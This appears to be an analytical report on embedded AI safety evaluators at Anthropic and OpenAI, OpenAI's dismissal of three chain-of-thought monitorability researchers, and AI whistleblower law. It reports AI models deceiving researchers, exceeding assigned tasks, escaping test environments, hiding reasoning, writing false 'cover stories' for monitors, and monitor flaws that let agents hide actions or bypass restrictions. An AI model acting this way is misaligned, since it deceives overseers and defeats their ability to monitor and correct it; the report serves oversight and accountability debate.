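In September, evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. The signatories wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies and be protected from retaliation. They also wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, Tom's Guide reported.

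METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to meeting these conditions, but the one with Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, does not. Faculty, whose selection was announced in September, is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic had been running a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its evaluation work. Faculty may do careful work, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. But a damning report from Faculty would embarrass Accenture's business partner.

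Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's work, so the project looks closer to technical help than to outside scrutiny.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence offered evaluators less than the letter did. President Trump and AI executives signed the one-page document in late September. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Independent evaluation was one of the accord's four safety measures, but the accord set no rules for how evaluators should work. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it.

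The accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to offer less than Altman had promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's November announcement linked the new assessments to its commitments under the accord. Zvi noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI can plausibly claim to have kept those vaguer commitments, so critics who want to use accountability politics have to keep quoting Altman's earlier pledge.

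### Trade secrets

Both companies had a serious reason to want some control over evaluators, because someone who spends months inside Anthropic could learn how it trains its models and then use that knowledge at OpenAI, even without meaning any harm. According to Reuters, the companies discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both companies, so keeping its teams separate is important.

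Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions such as letting researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

These risks don't justify every restriction. Someone familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. One example is model architecture, the basic design of the network, including how much a model can work out internally before it writes anything. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read, the model would be harder to monitor, and METR's team might have to guess why from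 its behaviour.

Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture because it fears leaks to other companies that evaluators may work for. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This compromise is sensible as long as METR can tell the public when Anthropic has refused a request, but it doesn't help if METR doesn't know enough to ask.

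### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to catch dangerous risk-taking early. It admitted the parallel is imperfect.

METR differs from bank examiners mainly in its legal power and how it is appointed. In the United States, federal law entitles examiners to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot refuse the examiners or choose different ones. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and no law requires Anthropic to keep it there. On the day Anthropic announced its terms, it also proposed a state-run system to California that would be much closer to bank supervision.

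METR compares better with bank examiners on financial independence. Examiners work for the regulator, though much of the regulator's money comes from mandatory fees on banks. METR takes no payment from Anthropic. Faculty, which Anthropic pays, resembles a consultant hired by a bank more than an examiner.

Six people can't watch everything at a company with more than 5,000 staff, though large banks have even fewer examiners relative to their size. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase had dozens of resident examiners and about a quarter of a million employees, and the examiners did not stop traders in its London office from losing about $6 billion. Bank examiners can rely on standard accounts and rules on how much capital a bank must hold, while METR's team has to work out what to measure as well as measure it.

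Bank regulators can also punish a bank by fining it, removing its executives or ordering it to stop a practice. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it fixed its management, and kept the limit for seven years. METR, by contrast, can publish a criticism or leave. Even bank examiners depend on political support, however. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee recently urged regulators to scrap new policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

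METR can tell the public what it thinks of Anthropic, a power that bank examiners mostly lack. Their findings about a particular bank are usually confidential, so depositors may learn nothing until the bank is in trouble. Since METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, its influence depends almost entirely on its right to speak publicly, which is why the October argument over publication mattered so much.

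### How close this comes to an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) that describe how much confidence an audit can support. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At higher levels, they have deeper access and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, they check continuously and could detect active deception by the company.

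OpenAI's four projects probably belong at the first level, because each is short and covers one subject, and OpenAI decides which material to provide. They may not meet even that level, since none involves judging OpenAI's practices against a standard.

METR's work at Anthropic could reach the second level because the team can examine the company's practices as well as its models, and can hear from staff directly. Whether it does will depend on how Anthropic carries out its promises day today, for example whether engineers answer the team's questions. The work is far from the fourth level, because a company determined to deceive METR could keep a project out of the tools the team uses, and the team might never find out.

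Better access won't solve the whole problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argued that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies don't yet make standard safety claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. If evaluators have to rely on private judgement, other researchers can't examine the evidence and work towards a standard. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

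### What the teams have published

None of the teams is known to have published findings under the autumn agreements by early December. METR published reports on the pace of research at Anthropic on 5 November, but Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

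The best evidence of what embedded evaluators can achieve comes from an earlier trial at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. The researchers could read OpenAI's code and documentation and speak to some of its technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found one flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions.

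OpenAI told the researchers it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using. It credited their work with strengthening the safeguards, though it was already expanding the monitoring system after the Hugging Face attack and might have found some of the flaws anyway. Their work had a clearer effect on practice than most outside tests have had. METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes, so nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed them.

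The public learned little from the trial. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the researchers had no independent right to disclose any redactions. They said they expected more openness in future.

Transluce's report should be an early test of that. Transluce starts its six weeks at OpenAI in early December and has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

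## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, while it was still negotiating terms with its evaluators. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its six-day inquiry into the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and all three denied sharing secrets with outsiders.

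They were well known in the field. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and coined the term "pacing", which was used in the July staff letter. By the three researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed that letter.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

In late 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Researchers call this writing a chain of thought, and it often reveals when a model is about to cheat. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called this benefit a "happy coincidence" in The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

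The benefit depends on how the models work. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, so for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back. Engineers could instead let the model feed its intermediate results back through its network repeatedly, as numbers, before it writes anything. This might make the model more capable, but people would have much less of its reasoning to read.

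Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper about this, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, before they joined OpenAI. Wang was a co-author, as were senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper argued that models' readable reasoning was worth preserving because it allowed monitoring, and that it could easily be lost. It recommended that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and release their models.

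In summer 2026, some AI company staff were discussing efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Balesni told The Wall Street Journal that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he had sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

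The researchers also wanted outside evaluators to have real access. Korbak said he had warned colleagues during the Hugging Face inquiry that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

### From a press report to the dismissals

The dispute over the new designs became public in September:

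- **1 September:** The Information, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's new model, Astra, uses a technique that makes it more powerful but reveals less of its thinking. Pachocki calls the report "confused", but says he is worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor.
- **3 September:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).
- **Later in September:** OpenAI opens an inquiry into the leak. Security staff call in several employees, including the three researchers, and ask the three to unlock their personal phones. They find that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Greenblatt.
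- **1 October:** about a week after the phone checks, OpenAI calls the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 pm and dismisses them.
- **8 October:** the researchers publish a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI.
- **9 October:** OpenAI's research leaders publish a reply.

It is still unclear whether The Information described Astra's design correctly, but the model does seem harder to monitor than its predecessors. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that OpenAI says so in its own documentation, and Korbak had been looking for the cause before OpenAI dismissed him.

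### What each side says

OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what they described in their letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It told NPR that each of them had broken the rules more than once and that the problem was wider than their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

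The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their own accounts in posts, interviews and a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through channels OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the inquiry as it went on |
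| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the email account was not itself a problem. Her case is the hardest to understand from outside, since that access is the only thing she says OpenAI accused her of.

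Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source. The three deny being the source, and so does Greenblatt. They argue that the article damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. This is plausible, because rival companies are unlikely to discuss their designs with people they suspect of talking to reporters. But someone who wanted to stop a design might leak it to create public pressure, so the argument doesn't prove that they weren't the source.

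The disappearing messages are also inconclusive. Korbak called them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and many people there do use them, but they erase the record that could have cleared him.

OpenAI had reason to worry about its own staff. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that on 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew about the recorder when it dismissed the three researchers, and nothing connects them to it.

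The researchers don't fully agree on why OpenAI fired them. Korbak wrote that he believed he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni first called the firings "pretextual", but later wrote that part of him hoped the cause was only a bad investigation by paranoid, tired people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

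The public evidence does not establish that anyone leaked information or that OpenAI retaliated against the researchers. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, since describing the information could reveal it. But that does not explain why, according to the researchers, OpenAI gave them no written account of what they had done wrong. OpenAI could also let someone independent examine the file in private.

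### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on that team. The reporters could not find out what information the two had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner disputed the charge, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said in an interview that year that OpenAI had earlier warned him for sending board members a memo about its weak security.

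In both cases, safety researchers showed a document to outside experts, thinking they had removed anything sensitive, and OpenAI disagreed. But company politics is another possible explanation for Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman five months earlier, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists him among the few employees who appear not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Nobody has reported a similar split behind the 2026 dismissals.

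In a third case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody could prove that a dismissal like this was retaliation, and that the remaining staff notice.

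### When advocacy looks like a leak

Balesni could not have run his campaign only inside OpenAI, because companies are unlikely to give up a powerful design unless their rivals do too. But his conversations with people outside were about model architecture, one of the things OpenAI most wants to keep secret. Even a proposal without technical details can hint at a company's plans, because if its staff suddenly want to ban a design, the company is probably considering it.

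An employee with permission to talk to an outsider may still not know exactly what that permission covers. The company can't easily check what the employee said, especially in an encrypted chat. If a secret then appears in the press, the people with the most outside contacts, who are also the people a safety campaign most needs, are the obvious suspects, whether or not they did anything wrong.

Written rules would help, and Korbak wants companies to write clear ones for contact with auditors. Anthropic gave its staff guidance of this kind in October, two weeks after the dismissals. An Anthropic engineer who tells METR's embedded team about a skipped test can point to that guidance.

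Anthropic's guidance would have helped Korbak more than Balesni, because it excludes model architecture, the subject of Balesni's proposal. The guidance covers conversations with METR, but Greenblatt worked for Redwood when he drafted his proposal. A company that wants its staff to negotiate with rivals over dangerous designs would need a separate rule, perhaps with a named person who approves each document before staff share it outside the company.

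### Warnings OpenAI ignored and a launch it cancelled

OpenAI says it encourages staff to raise concerns. Two other episodes that became public in the same week as the dismissals give some evidence of what happens when employees do.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported on 29 September, in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, that two employees had emailed top executives months before the summer's hacks because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The employees said executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, and added no new security measures. *The New York Times*, which published the report, had seen the messages.

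Outsiders had trouble getting OpenAI's attention too. In July, the security firm Hacktron found a way into the company's systems that could have let it read employees' Slack messages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, first told Hacktron it was "pretty sad" that the firm had gone to such lengths, then apologised, and OpenAI paid $6,500 for the discovery. In September, the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' chat logs on a compromised device. The report went unaddressed until one of the foundation's researchers contacted Stuckey directly, along with friends at OpenAI.

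Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces staff complaints to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the source code could see technical details of projects they did not work on. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. In August 2026, a senior executive moved a quarter of the engineers in OpenAI's production division to security infrastructure, according to UA.News, which cites one source. Staff had wanted roughly this for years, but the move came a month after the Hugging Face hack, which explains the timing much better than their warnings do.

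The cancelled launch is better evidence for OpenAI's claim. On 28 September, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been expected in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the company's standard for staying within its permissions and telling users what it had done, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. Frenkel and colleagues attribute the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

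Staff helped to stop a release three days before OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, but the company was under unusual pressure at the time. The week before, it had disclosed that its latest model had got through new safeguards and reached the internet, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Another embarrassing incident could have hurt it more than cancelling an upgrade to a model that was less than a month old. The researchers who found the faults were also testing a product for the company, which is a much safer way to object than taking a proposal to outsiders.

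### Did the feared effects follow?

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work, but the project the two agreed on in November was narrower than METR had proposed. The dismissals may have made OpenAI more cautious, but the narrow terms are weak evidence of this because OpenAI had been seeking tight control over evaluators before the dispute became public.

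They also feared that colleagues would stop speaking openly. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that people still at OpenAI had said they were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would not dare to tell the auditors "what's really going on". These reports come from people with a grievance, but frightened staff would also be most likely to confide in former colleagues.

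People familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic were still talking in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen of them. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them, behavior the monitorability campaign had hoped to prevent.

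The article shows that the dismissals did not silence everyone, but not that staff felt safe. Its sources came from inside and outside both companies, so only some can have been OpenAI employees. Staff may also feel safer talking anonymously to a reporter than openly to an auditor whose contacts the company knows about. If so, the dismissals could reduce the careful, authorised contact that OpenAI says it wants, while the leaks it was trying to stop continue. The embedded evaluators could test this by reporting how many employees approached them and how many refused to talk.

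OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment, "including from OpenAI". The companies have not announced one. The researchers' campaign got OpenAI to endorse the principle, but there is no sign yet that OpenAI has given up a design because of it.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report lawbreaking to someone in authority. A researcher who shows an outside expert a proposal about a legal but risky design is not reporting lawbreaking, and the expert is not someone in authority. The table compares the main rules that might apply to AI staff.

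| Rules | What staff can report | Whom they can tell | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own requirements | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | In force since January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower rules | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities or, in limited circumstances, the public | In force |
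| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Federal officials, Congress, or managers and colleagues with authority to act | Pending |

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, as the work of all three researchers probably did. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. That burden would put much more pressure on OpenAI to produce its evidence than the researchers' letter did.

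The researchers would have difficulty identifying a protected report. Balesni's conversations with an executive and a board member could qualify if he reasonably believed that unreadable models posed a specific danger of catastrophe. Under the law, a model escaping its developer's control is one such danger. But OpenAI could answer that he was arguing for an industry policy rather than reporting a danger. His messages to Greenblatt and Korbak's to METR would not qualify, because the law does not list outside researchers or evaluators among the people to whom staff can make protected reports. Wang would have to show that OpenAI used the email as a pretext for dismissing her over a protected report.

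The EU rules would probably not help OpenAI's California staff, and they also mainly cover breaches of law. The federal bill would cover more people than SB 53 because it includes contractors and former employees in any role. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A separate House draft from June 2026 combines whistleblower protections with a three-year override of state rules on AI development, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Depending on its final wording, the draft could replace California's protections as well as add to them.

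The two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring have a better claim to protection than the three researchers. They reported a specific weakness in the company's testing to people with the authority to act on it, and OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments. The two employees would still have to show that they had reasonably feared harm on the scale the law requires, a threshold that Anthropic borrowed for its draft federal bill.

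To protect contact like Korbak's, legislators would have to add independent evaluators to the list of people with whom staff can safely share information. The Right to Warn signatories asked companies for such a channel in 2024. Legislators would also have to decide how much staff could reveal about a model's design, since a rule that excluded architecture would not protect warnings about the danger these researchers were trying to raise.
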